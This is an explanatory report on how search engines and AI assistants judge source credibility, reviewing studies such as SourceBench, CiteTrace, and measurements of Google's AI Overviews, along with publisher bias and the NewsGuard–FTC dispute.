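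3. The system gives recent articles more weight. An article from the same year as the site's latest counts in full, one from the year before counts half, and one from the year before that a third.
4. A decision tree, a simple set of branching rules learned from other rated sites, turns the weighted totals into a rating of low, medium or high.

The share of factual articles had by far the most influence on the decision tree, followed by the share free of propaganda, while page design had no influence. This matches how fact-checkers judge websites, but many of the Stanford students did the opposite.

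The comparison slightly favors the decision tree, which had learned from 240 other sites where Media Bias/Fact Check sets the boundaries between its ratings. GPT-5.5 had no such training. In a separate test on all 300 sites, GPT-5.5 read up to five articles from each and got only 59% right. Reading the text is evidently not enough without also checking it and learning those boundaries.

The method also fails when it has too few articles from a site. Its data contained only one Fox News article, which was accurate and neutral, so it rated the site high, while Media Bias/Fact Check rated it low. Its mistakes involved sites with fewer than eight articles, so Eldifrawi and colleagues recommend using more than eight. A new site may not have published that many, in which case an assistant should treat its credibility as unknown.

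These results differ from those of AuthorityBench, where reading the text usually made ratings worse, because AuthorityBench was predicting how many people link to a site. A site's articles are poor evidence of that, but they are good evidence of whether it gets its facts right, which is the only one of the two that is much use to an assistant.

### Bing's model-made labels

*Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023), by Paul Thomas and colleagues, describes how Microsoft's Bing uses language models to label search results for relevance on a large scale. The researchers began with labels from real searchers, who knew what they had wanted, and adjusted the model's instructions until its labels agreed with the searchers' labels.

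The model was as accurate as human labellers and agreed with real searchers more closely than outside contractors did, at a fraction of the cost. Its labels also helped Microsoft train better ranking systems. However, rewording the instructions could change the model's accuracy, so a developer has to test the exact wording and retest it after changing the model.

In one version of the instructions, the model scored how well a page matched the searcher's intent and how trustworthy it was before giving an overall score. But the researchers checked the overall score against searchers' judgments, and searchers can tell whether a page about leg cramps was what they were looking for but usually not whether it was true. Bing's success is therefore good evidence that a model can apply something like Needs Met, but weak evidence that it can judge trust.

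### Who can apply which part

| Part of the standard | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the query | Reliable for ordinary queries, less so for technical or recent subjects | At least as good as paid raters at Bing |
| Type of publisher | Reliable with short, concrete rules | Good for well-known names and official domains, but they confuse similar names |
| Reputation | Unmeasured among Google's raters, and time limits get in the way | Models agree with one another, but only moderately with experts |
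| Accuracy of the content | Weak without expertise or time to check | Promising when the model searches for evidence, on a small test |
| Whether a respected source is wrong this time | Little evidence | Little evidence |

The top rows are the easiest to write as concrete questions, and a mistake in the last row would do the most harm. A developer could let models judge relevance and publisher type, which would give experts more time for the few high-stakes pages where a trusted publisher contradicts the rest of the evidence. Experts will sometimes disagree too, and the assistant should then tell the user so instead of averaging their ratings into a score.

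## How AI answers score when their sources are rated

Experts can't check every source an assistant cites, but even an imperfect rater can help compare assistants, because many random mistakes cancel out over thousands of pages. In 2026, two groups of researchers rated the sources behind AI answers with standards partly borrowed from Google's rater guidelines, and two others measured Google's AI Overviews. All four looked at whether assistants cite good sources, and three also checked whether the answers represent those sources faithfully. There is much less evidence on whether better sources make answers more accurate.

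### SourceBench

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) ran 100 queries through 12 systems: eight language models that search the web, three search tools built for AI, and Google Search. The queries were split evenly among shopping requests, claims to check, debates, questions from the forum Quora, and puzzles that require combining several facts. A language model then gave each of the 3,996 cited pages eight scores from 1 to 5.

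| Score | What earns a 5 | Nearest idea in Google's rater guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Content relevance | A full answer to the query | Needs Met, which supplies the labels |
| Factual accuracy | Claims backed by primary sources | Accuracy of the main content |
| Objectivity | A neutral tone and several viewpoints | None, since a one-sided editorial can rate High |
| Freshness | A date within the past 6 to 12 months | Up-to-date results, under Needs Met |
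| Author accountability | A named author with credentials that readers can check | Finding out who created the content |
| Ownership accountability | Public owners, funding and contact details | Finding out who is responsible for the site |
| Domain authority | A government, university, major news or long-established site | Reputation research |
| Layout clarity | No intrusive ads | Ads that obstruct the main content |

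The overall score runs to 100 and gives the first three scores one and a half times the weight of the others.

| System | Overall | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Domain authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.1 | 3.92 | 4.77 | 4.74 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83.4 | 4.33 | 4.51 | 4.33 |
| Gensee | 81.8 | 4.44 | 4.43 | 4.10 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 4.24 | 4.21 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.3 | 4.21 | 4.22 | 4.08 |
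| Exa | 80.1 | 3.65 | 4.12 | 4.24 |
| Google Search | 79.9 | 3.95 | 4.22 | 4.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.4 | 3.63 | 4.13 | 3.99 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.0 | 3.63 | 4.10 | 3.96 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 78.5 | 3.69 | 4.08 | 4.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.3 | 3.52 | 4.00 | 4.06 |
| Tavily | 78.3 | 3.55 | 4.07 | 4.16 |

GPT-5 came first on six of the eight scores but only sixth on relevance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have since released newer generations of models, so the ranking is out of date.

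Jin and colleagues also checked what share of each system's sources appeared in the first five pages of Google's results. Tavily had the largest share, at 55%, and GPT-5 the smallest. They conclude that a single keyword search misses most good sources. That may be true of GPT-5's sources, but Google's top five results still scored higher than five of the systems.

### How far to trust the SourceBench scores

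The model rater's accuracy is uncertain. Two graduate students scored 45 pages by hand, and the researchers compared the model's scores with the students' average. The researchers report that the model stayed within 0.5 points on every score, but their table shows average errors of 0.56 for relevance, 0.54 for ownership and 0.91 for freshness. They also chose the examples in the model's instructions from the same 45 pages, so its errors on new pages may well be larger.

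GPT-5's lead is probably too big for these errors to explain, but the other 11 systems are within 0.22 points of each other on a plain average of the eight scores. Random errors would mostly cancel out over the 330 or so pages per system, but a consistent bias, such as a preference for famous names, would remain.

The paper discloses that one of its authors, Yiying Zhang, is affiliated with GenseeAI, whose search tool came third. In a follow-up experiment, a DeepSeek model without reasoning scored 76.0 using Gensee, and a DeepSeek model with reasoning scored 75.8 using Tavily. The paper concludes that good search can substitute for reasoning and even outperform it. The 0.2-point gap is much too small to show that search outperforms reasoning, and someone without a stake in Gensee should repeat the experiment.

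The scoring rules also automatically give any page with a .gov or .edu address the top score of 5 for domain authority, even if it is a hacked university page that sells pills. Google tells its raters to put government and university pages through the same harm screen as all other pages.

The other scores can't fully correct this, because SourceBench adds them up:

overall = 100 × [1.5 × (relevance + accuracy + objectivity) + the other five scores] ÷ 47.5

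Suppose a government page is demonstrably false, so it gets 1 for factual accuracy but 5 for everything else. Its overall score is 87.4, higher than the average for every system except GPT-5. Under Google's guidelines, a serious reason for distrust overrides all of a page's strengths, and a page with a harmful falsehood gets the Lowest rating. A developer who uses the eight scores should keep that rule, for instance by rejecting any page that scores 1 or 2 for accuracy before calculating overall scores.

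### CiteTrace

Seo, Jeong and colleagues built a much larger dataset, CiteTrace, for *Verified Misguidance*, published in May 2026. They took 400 questions from each of 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and put all 11,200 to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity within 15 days in March and April 2026. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer releases have since replaced all three. After discarding pages they couldn't retrieve and text they couldn't judge, they had 761,495 citations to score.

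The paper uses "verified misguidance" to mean a citation to a real, working page that may still mislead the reader. It tests for this in three ways, each scored from 1 to 5, and counts a score of 1 or 2 as a failure.

1. Purpose: does the source's purpose fit what the user wants? An advert is a poor fit for a factual question.
2. Suitability: is this type of source credible enough for its subject?
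3. Fidelity: does the page support the sentence that cites it?

The suitability score comes from a table that rates six types of source in each of ten subjects. The researchers based it on the CRAAP checklist and Google's definition of high-stakes topics. In medicine, law and finance, only official bodies and research papers get a 5. Wikis, forums, blogs and social media get a 1 in medicine and law, but wikis and forums get a 5 in software, where programmers rely on sites like Stack Overflow. In shopping, travel and everyday subjects, no source type scores below 3. A hundred specialists, ten per subject, independently rated the same combinations, and their consensus was always less than two points from the researchers' score.

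This is a clever way to make a vague standard consistent. A language model only has to identify a page's subject and type, and the table then determines the rating. GPT-4o mini, the model used, agreed well with human annotators on every classification, with kappas between 0.79 and 0.88.

The table doesn't allow for exceptions. The CDC's rewritten page on vaccines and autism would get a 5 because it is an official source on medicine. A patient's blog about living with liver cancer would get a 1, even if the user had asked what the treatment feels like, a question for which Google accepts experience as enough. The paper criticises earlier methods for treating a source's quality as fixed regardless of the question, but its own suitability score also depends only on the source. The question affects only the purpose score.

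### Unsuitable sources and unfaithful citations

Of all the citations, 27.1% came from unsuitable sources, 30.6% were unfaithful and 5.1% had the wrong purpose. The published breakdown implies that about 53% failed at least one of the three tests.

The figure for unfaithful citations covers sentences that the cited page doesn't support at all or for which it offers only loosely related support. It leaves out citations where the answer reversed what the page says or turned a cautious claim into a certain one, because those got a 3 and passed.

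On high-stakes topics, 38.3% of citations came from unsuitable sources, compared with 21.1% on other topics. Part of this gap comes from the table itself, in which no citation on shopping or everyday life can count as unsuitable. The comparison shows that any extra selectivity on high-stakes topics falls well short of what the stricter standard requires, but it doesn't show that models choose worse sources for medical questions.

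The models that chose the most suitable sources tended to represent them less faithfully, and none of the ten models did well on both measures. GPT-5 took 42% of its citations from official bodies, and only 8.0% of its sources were unsuitable, but 42.3% of its citations were unfaithful. Only 12.3% of Claude Haiku 4.5's citations were unfaithful, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable, and it took nearly a third of its citations from blogs and social media.

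There are two reasons for caution about this trade-off. First, the companies' software marks citations differently. Anthropic and Google supplied the cited passage directly, but for OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the researchers judged two sentences around each citation marker. Those sentences can include a claim that belongs to another source, which would make GPT-5 look less faithful than it is. Second, the ten models come from five companies, so they amount to little more than five independent cases.

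Scores depended much more on the company than on the model. Differences between companies accounted for 96% of the variation in suitability among the models and 88% of the variation in fidelity. If ten unrelated models were paired at random, the pairs would account for about 44% on average, so 96% is far above the average expected by chance. Individual comparisons show the same pattern for suitability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 differed by less than 1.6 percentage points in unsuitable sources. Perplexity's reasoning model chose sources hardly any better than its standard model did, though it was unfaithful in 18.0% of its citations, compared with 34.1% for the standard model.

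Seo and colleagues suspect that each company's search system largely determines which sources its models cite, though they couldn't test this by swapping the search systems. If they are right, a developer should apply a standard for sources to the search results, because a better model won't make up for poor results.

In its abstract, the paper reports that up to 96% of users encounter at least one misleading citation, but in its introduction the figure is up to 90%. The detailed results support the higher figure, but they count answers rather than users. The share of answers with at least one failed citation ranged from 71.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 96.1% for xAI's reasoning model. This measure is harsh on assistants that cite many sources. If each citation independently had a 20% chance of failing, 89% of answers with ten citations would contain a failure.

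Depending on the model, 2.1% to 15.5% of citations pointed to pages that no longer existed. One model cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment, an excellent source, at an address the government had shut down months earlier.

### The sources behind AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are a more direct test of the rater guidelines, because they draw on a ranking system that Google developed using raters' scores. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google showed an overview for 13.7% of the searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

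The researchers used an existing list that combines several credibility ratings of websites, mostly news sites, into one score from 0 to 1. They compared the sites each overview cited with the ordinary results for the same search.

| Ordinary results included | Average score, AI Overview's sources | Average score, ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| First result only | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| Top three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
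| Top five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| Top ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The overviews' sources were clearly more credible than the first page of search results as a whole, largely because half of the links on those pages led to social media and similar sites, compared with 14% of the overviews' citations. But the first result was on average slightly more credible than the sites the overviews cited. The comparison leaves out about 40% of the sites the overviews cited and half of those in the ordinary results, because the list had no score for them.

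About 30% of the sites cited in overviews didn't appear on the first page of results. Google runs related searches in the background, which probably explains many of these citations. The missing sites were slightly more credible than the cited sites that did appear, so the extra searches don't seem to make the sources less credible.

Xu and colleagues also split the overviews into 98,020 claims, compared them with the cited pages, and found that 11.0% were unsupported. For most of these, no cited page mentioned the claim, but for 2.7% of all claims a cited page contradicted it. The researchers couldn't read social media pages, which might have supported some of the unsupported claims. If the pages did support all of those, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

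Sport accounted for half of the searches, and only 74 of the overviews were about health. In those 74, 94.8% of the claims were supported.

### AI Overviews on health

A larger study of health questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), found worse results. Between 16 and 18 September 2026, the team asked Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published with marking schemes written by doctors. Google answered 96.4% of them with an overview. Google has since released its Gemini 4 models, so today's overviews may differ.

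Overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages in the top five ordinary results. Cleveland Clinic supplied 8.0% of those results but 4.7% of the overviews' citations, and Britain's National Health Service (NHS) supplied 3.1% of the results but 1.5% of the citations. Commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline had a larger share of the citations than of the results.

The researchers then scored the pages on six criteria from two older checklists for medical websites, such as whether the page names a qualified author, gives a date and discloses its funding. The overviews' sources did worse on four criteria and about the same on the other two. The differences were small, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation. Government and academic publishers pass one criterion automatically, much like the shortcut in SourceBench, and this favours the ordinary results because they include more of those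 publishers.

Citations often failed to support the sentences they were attached to. After correcting for errors made by the software that checked the citations, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that 56.7% of cited statements had support, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview's advice to keep the child awake did not appear in any of the pages cited for it. A further fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

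This looks very different from the 11% of unsupported claims in the spring study. The questions were harder, but the two studies also measured support differently. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited anywhere in the overview contained it. Agnoli and colleagues accepted only the pages cited for that particular statement, which is the test that matters to a reader who clicks the link beside a sentence.

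A language model graded the answers against the doctors' marking schemes. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of the points for completeness. Omissions caused 89% of the lost accuracy points, and short answers will always do badly on a scheme that rewards detail. More worryingly, where doctors had listed specific false or harmful claims to avoid, 22.2% of overviews made at least one of them. Overviews did much better in emergencies, telling people to seek care with the right urgency 94.9% of the time.

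The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) had already reported in January that a Google AI overview advised pancreatic cancer patients against eating fatty food. Specialists warned that this contradicts what doctors normally recommend and that patients who followed it could be more likely to die, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). Another overview wrongly listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer.

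Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026) reports Google's reply that the vast majority of its overviews were factual and that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots". Google also said that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts it has long shown above its results. The reply was partly reasonable, because an investigation that looks for bad answers can't establish how common they are. But "the vast majority" is hard to assess without a published error rate, and the September study suggests that serious mistakes aren't rare on difficult questions.

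Google also says its overviews tell people when to seek expert advice. In a later article, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory reported that the company was playing down its warnings that the advice might be wrong.

### News answers

The largest study of news answers was *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. All four assistants have changed a great deal since then.

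The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, according to EBU (2025). Serious sourcing problems appeared in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. ASIS International reports that Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants. It also reports signs of progress, since an earlier BBC study found significant problems in 51% of answers and the comparable figure in the new study was 37%.

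Public broadcasters have a stake in how assistants use and credit their work, which may have made the journalists stricter about sourcing. But many of the faults they found are matters of fact. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion document, lists 14 kinds of sourcing fault, including missing sources, invented links, outdated articles, inappropriate use of partisan sources, and cited pages that don't contain the claim.

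Two of its examples are wrong answers that cited good publishers, so a score for the publisher's reputation would not have caught them. Asked who the Pope was in May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis, who had died, although the page it cited correctly named Leo XIV. Copilot said that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It had accurately reported a 2023 story by CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, but the story was out of date because Sweden had joined in 2024.

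### Do better sources make better answers?

SourceBench offers some evidence that systems with more accurate sources get more answers right. Jin and colleagues report this pattern after comparing the source scores of nine systems with how often each one solved the multi-fact puzzles. The correlation in the published figures is strong, at about 0.83. Because there were only nine systems, GPT-5, which came first on both measures, has a large influence on this result. It may simply be better at both finding sources and solving puzzles.

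The paper also reports that author accountability was negatively correlated with correct answers, meaning that systems that cited more pages by named, qualified authors did worse. But its figures give a positive correlation of about 0.41, which becomes negative, at about −0.36, only if GPT-5 is left out. A negative correlation would be plausible, because the puzzles come from Wikipedia articles, which have no named author. The source scores also cover all 100 queries, although the answers come from only 20 of them. The finding is too fragile to justify either ignoring authors or preferring them.

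Systems with better-rated sources weren't more likely to acknowledge disagreement on debates. GPT-5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gensee had the three highest overall scores for their sources, but the three lowest scores for recognising that a question was in dispute.

The September study of health answers is more informative because doctors had decided what a good answer should contain. It found almost no connection between sources and answers:

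- Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate or complete (a correlation of 0.01).
- Overviews whose sources named their authors, dates and funding did very slightly worse (−0.05).
- Overviews with higher scores on the other checklist, which includes whether a qualified author or institution stands behind the page, did slightly better (0.10).
- Overviews with no citations earned 40.4% of the points for accuracy and completeness, compared with 39.2% for those with citations.

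One explanation is that Gemini answers mostly from what it learned in training and finds pages to link to afterwards, which Google's account of AI Overviews allows for. In a similar case in CiteTrace, all ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil, but Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs that mostly didn't support what the models had written.

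Sources may still matter despite these weak correlations. Each overview had only about four checkable statements, so a single mistake by the checking software could change its support rate by 25 percentage points, and noise like that hides real connections. Most of the lost points were also for omissions, where there was no sentence for a citation to support. Google's ranking had already removed most of the worst pages, which left less room for the remaining differences to affect the scores. When Yao and colleagues filtered a deliberately mixed set of pages for authority, accuracy rose by at least 13 percentage points.

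Better sources probably help most when the alternatives are bad and the model relies on what it reads. Agnoli and colleagues recommend that Google make Gemini prefer academic and government sites. That would help readers who follow the links, but their results give little reason to expect that this change alone would make the answers more accurate.

A direct test would give one model the same health questions three times: with no sources, with the pages Google now supplies, and with pages chosen under a stricter standard. Doctors would grade the answers without knowing which sources the model had been given. If the stricter standard produced better citations but no better answers, the developer would know to work next on how the model uses its sources.

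## Which publishers and viewpoints the standards favour

A stricter standard would also change who gets read. Any rule that sends people to some publishers sends fewer to others, and the publishers that lose out often call the rule biased. They could mean that it favours:

- reliability: sources that really are right more often
- prominence: sources that are better known, whatever their accuracy
- a viewpoint: sources that take a particular side

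A standard is meant to favour reliable sources. Favouring sources for their fame or politics is a fault, but it can produce the same pattern of citations. If an assistant cites a large liberal newspaper far more often than a small conservative website, the counts alone can't show whether the cause is the newspaper's accuracy, fame or politics. A developer can investigate by varying one of these while holding the others constant, for instance by comparing equally accurate outlets of similar size but different politics. The main difficulty is measuring accuracy without relying on somebody's opinion of the outlets.

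Even a justified preference for reliable sources can go too far. Suppose a newspaper gets 95% of its facts right and a blog gets 85% right, their mistakes are independent, and they contradict each other on a yes-or-no question. The newspaper then has about a 77% chance of being right. Siding with it is the better bet, but an assistant that does so without mentioning the blog leaves out the right answer in nearly a quarter of these disputes, even though the blog is only ten percentage points less accurate.

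### Established institutions and small sites

When raters research a reputation, they look for awards, press coverage and Wikipedia entries, all of which large organisations collect more easily. These signals also overlap. Wikipedia's editors normally want substantial coverage in independent publications before they accept an article about an organisation, so the entry is partly evidence of the same coverage. Someone who treats an award, a profile and a Wikipedia entry as three separate recommendations may be counting the same attention from journalists three times. Awards also depend on who is eligible and who enters. Only American news organisations can win a Pulitzer Prize for journalism, for example, so a rater learns nothing from a Nairobi newspaper's lack of one.

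This complaint is mainly about prominence. Prominence is some evidence of reliability, because a big publisher can afford fact-checkers and more people will notice its mistakes. But it is much weaker evidence on subjects where the best-informed people are amateurs, such as repairing an old sewing machine.

The rater guidelines give a small site run by a careful hobbyist a fair chance of a good Page Quality rating. Google tells raters that a page's type doesn't determine its rating, and that forum pages, gossip pages and PDFs can all be among the best or the worst on the web. A missing reputation counts neither for nor against a site. The guidelines also have a separate section on forums and question-and-answer pages, and Google expanded its advice on these pages in November 2023.

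A fair rating alone won't get a hobbyist cited, so a developer could add a rule that the assistant should cite whoever did the work. If a hobbyist measures how loud 20 vacuum cleaners are and a national magazine reports the results, the assistant should link to the hobbyist, provided the measurements are sound. This would be fairer to small publishers and let readers check the method.

Some independent publishers say Google did the reverse. Google launched its "helpful content" update in August 2022, released another version in September 2023, and merged the system into its main ranking software in March 2024. HouseFresh, a small site that tests air purifiers, reported losing about 90% of its search traffic. Its managing editor, Gisele Navarro, complained that large lifestyle magazines had taken its place with recommendations for products they hadn't tested. Google told the BBC in May 2024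 that it launches changes only after rigorous testing confirms they will help users.

If Navarro is right about the magazines, prominent sites are clearly outranking more reliable ones, which goes against the guidelines, since they value reviews by people who have used the product. But we can't tell from complaints like this how common the problem is. Some sites lose visitors in every ranking update, and those that gain visitors have little reason to write about it. A fair test would take a sample of small sites before an update and have experts compare their pages with the ones that replaced them, without knowing which were which. Google's own tests don't settle the matter either, because results could improve for searchers on average even if a few thousand good sites lost visitors unfairly.

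It is also hard to say how far the rater guidelines were responsible, since the ranking software only approximates them. HouseFresh could have satisfied every rater and still lost its traffic if the software relied on signs of quality that only big publishers have.

### Language and place

Raters apply the cultural standards of their own locale, and Google instructs them to tell their employer if they don't know the place and its language well. Local standards make sense for deciding whether a picture is offensive or which sport people mean by "football".

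Reputation research is a risky way to decide whom to trust. In a country where the government owns the main newspapers and controls the medical association, a rater who researches the health ministry's reputation will find glowing coverage and a recommendation from a professional society. The rater could follow the guidelines carefully and still favour the government's viewpoint.

An assistant that serves many countries can avoid some of this by considering whether a claim's truth depends on the user's location. For example, a pregnant user in Tanzania might ask in Swahili about a malaria drug.

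| Part of the question | Does the answer depend on the country? | Where the assistant should look |
|---|---|---|
| Can the drug harm the baby? | No | The best medical evidence from anywhere |
| Does it work against the local parasites? | Yes, because resistance varies | Recent studies from the region |
| Do clinics supply it, and at what price? | Yes | Tanzanian official and local sources |

For claims like the first, an assistant can also check sources from several countries against each other. When the CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism, an assistant could have compared it with the advice of health agencies abroad, over which the US health secretary has no authority. Agreement between agencies is weaker evidence if they have copied one another, but a sudden departure by one of them is a useful warning.

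Search engines have good reasons to prefer pages in a language the user can read. The rater guidelines have separate sections on foreign-language results and on English results in places where English isn't the main language. An assistant can translate, so it has less reason to answer a Swahili question only from Swahili pages if the best review of the evidence is in English. However, a user who can't read English can't check the citation, so the assistant should say that it has translated the source and, if possible, add a reliable page in Swahili.

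Models don't appear to balance these considerations well on their own. *Faux Polyglot* (Sharma, Murray and Xiao, 2024) tested how language models use retrieved documents in several languages. The models favoured documents in the language of the question, both when retrieving them and when writing answers. When no documents were in that language, they favoured those in languages with a lot of text online, such as English. They did this for questions of both fact and opinion.

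The preference for English favours prominence, since it rewards the languages in which people have published most. The preference for the user's own language can also favour one viewpoint. If two people ask about a border dispute in the languages of the two countries, each may receive their own side's account without knowing that the other got a different answer. For such questions, an assistant should search in both languages and say which country each source comes from.

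Researching a publisher's reputation is also harder in languages other than English. English Wikipedia has more than seven million articles and the Swahili edition has around a hundred thousand, so the lack of a Wikipedia entry is much weaker evidence about a Tanzanian newspaper than about an American one. A developer who applies the same reputation test everywhere will mark down publishers for working in a language that few Wikipedia volunteers write in.

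### Partisan lean in search results

American conservatives have long accused Google of favouring liberal news sites. *The Economist* tested the accusation in *Google rewards reputable reporting, not left-wing politics* (2019). It built a statistical model to predict how often each site should appear in Google's news results, based on factors such as its audience and accuracy ratings. If Google favoured the left, liberal sites would have appeared more often than predicted and conservative ones less often. *The Economist* found no such pattern and attributed the differences between sites to reach and reliability.

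That is reasonable evidence against a deliberate preference for liberal sites, but it depends on the accuracy ratings. A critic who thinks fact-checkers lean left will object that the study's prediction included their bias, so the study could not detect the same bias in Google's results. Checking a sample of the sites' factual claims directly would answer this objection better than more ratings would.

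For *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search* (2023), Robertson, Green and colleagues recorded the search results and browsing of volunteers around the US elections of 2018 and 2020. The volunteers chose more news that matched their politics, and more unreliable news, than Google had shown them. Robertson and colleagues therefore attribute much of the partisan lean in what people read to their own choices.

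Neither explanation applies well to assistants, because someone reading a single answer can't skip to the next result. Google says that searches involving many perspectives need results that reflect the "natural diversity" of points of view. Ten different links can do that, but an assistant has to do it within a few sentences, which means deciding how much space each side deserves.

An assistant should give each view on a factual question as much space as the evidence warrants. Source reliability can't settle a question of values, such as whether taxes should be higher, so an assistant that cites only one side's newspapers favours that side's viewpoint even if every article is accurate. The guidelines' clause about confidence in public institutions could have a similar effect, because it gives established bodies an advantage in disputes about themselves.

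### What models do with an outlet's name

A model can favour certain publishers even without a rule about sources. Yang and Menczer found that most models rate left-leaning outlets higher than experts do. This finding doesn't show whether an outlet's name changes which article a model picks.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 fairly small models from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. In controlled experiments, the researchers gave each model two news stories with the same meaning, each labelled with a different outlet, and asked it to choose the one with higher journalistic standards. They balanced the order of the stories, ran every pairing of outlets and calculated how often the model chose each outlet. A model unaffected by the labels would have chosen each outlet about half the time.

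The researchers ran similar experiments with papers labelled by journal and products labelled by online shop. Larger models tended to have stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences largely agreed on the ranking. Preferences were stronger for news outlets than for journals or shops.

Some of these preferences were sensible and others weren't, as a few of the results show:

| Choice | Chosen in one condition | Chosen in another |
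|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 96% for health papers | 19% for computer vision papers |
| Best Buy, an electronics retailer | 97% for electronics | 51% for groceries |
| Associated Press Fact Check (GPT-4.1 Nano) | 80% under its full name | 53% under its handle on X, @apfactcheck |

The first two rows suggest that models have learned what each source is good at, rather than just favouring famous names. The third row shows a mistake, because the name and the handle belong to the same organisation. Models were also inconsistent about credentials. They often treated an outlet described as "established in" a given year differently from one described by its age, although both descriptions give the same information. Some models preferred outlets with more followers, and others preferred those with fewer.

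The researchers then used real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that collects coverage from the left, the centre and the right. A model had to choose one of three articles under six conditions:

1. The outlets' names were hidden.
2. The names were visible.
3. The names were visible and the instructions said not to favour any outlet.
4. In the last three conditions, the researchers swapped labels between two of the political groups: left and right, left and centre, or centre and right.

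Most of the larger models favoured articles labelled with left-leaning or centrist outlets. When the researchers put those labels on right-leaning articles, the models tended to choose them. Much of the models' apparent political preference for certain articles is therefore a preference for certain outlets. Telling the models not to be biased did little to reduce their preference for the left and centre, and sometimes increased it.

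This experiment can't show whether the models were responding to reliability, prominence or viewpoint, because nobody checked which articles were accurate. An outlet's name is legitimate evidence when a reader can't verify a story, and some of these outlets may deserve their advantage. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences are desirable. They tested the prominence explanation crudely, by counting how often outlets appear alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. Fox News appeared often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high, so models evidently learn more about an outlet than how often it appears with that phrase.

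The models were also from 2024 and 2025 and were small even for that time. The preferences grew with model size, so there is no reason to assume that today's much larger models are free of them, but the exact percentages are out of date.

In another experiment, GPT-4.1 Nano chose between sellers on Amazon. It picked the cheapest 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to prioritise price. For the fastest delivery, the figures were 53.9% and 69.3%. Telling the model what to look for therefore worked better than telling models what to ignore, which they largely failed to do. A developer should probably tell an assistant to prefer an article that links to the court ruling, for example, rather than tell it to ignore which newspaper published the article.

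An assistant could also judge an article's evidence with the outlet's name hidden, then judge it again with the name shown. The difference between the two judgements would show how much the name influenced the assistant, and a large difference would be a reason to look for another source.

### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

A developer could buy ratings from a specialist company instead of leaving these preferences to the model. NewsGuard has rated more than 35,000 publishers for reliability and licenses its ratings to other companies, some of which use them to decide where to advertise. Its dispute with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) illustrates some of the risks.

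The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, accused NewsGuard in November 2024 of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative and independent media. On 20 May 2025 the FTC demanded records of NewsGuard's ratings, methods and customers going back to 2018. It said it was investigating whether advertisers and advertising agencies had illegally agreed to withhold advertising from certain publishers.

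NewsGuard says that the government is punishing it for its opinions. In its petition against the demand, NewsGuard (2026) denied favouring the left and pointed out that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, the *Washington Examiner* higher than the *Daily Beast*, and the *Daily Caller* higher than *Daily Kos*. These examples disprove the claim that NewsGuard always favours liberal outlets, but three pairs chosen by one side in a lawsuit don't rule out a smaller bias. A lower average score for conservative outlets wouldn't prove bias either, since they might have made more mistakes. Testing for bias would require giving NewsGuard's analysts articles without the outlets' names, or checking the outlets' claims independently.

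In March 2026, Ferguson's *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* rejected NewsGuard's accusation of retaliation. NewsGuard was one of 17 recipients with demands still outstanding, including advertising agencies and trade associations that hadn't published anything like its ratings. The order also argues that legal costs are a normal part of any investigation, and that NewsGuard hadn't changed what it published in the nine months since the demand. The number of recipients is a fair point in the FTC's favour. But Ferguson was also the official NewsGuard accused, so his order shouldn't carry the weight of an independent ruling.

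By then NewsGuard had sued. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the FTC dropped the demand on 16 April 2026 and told the court it no longer needed the records because it had settled with three advertising companies. UPI reported that the companies, Dentsu, Publicis and WPP, didn't admit wrongdoing. The settlement bars them from directing advertising based on views about the "veracity of news reporting" or a publisher's "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless an advertiser explicitly asks them to.

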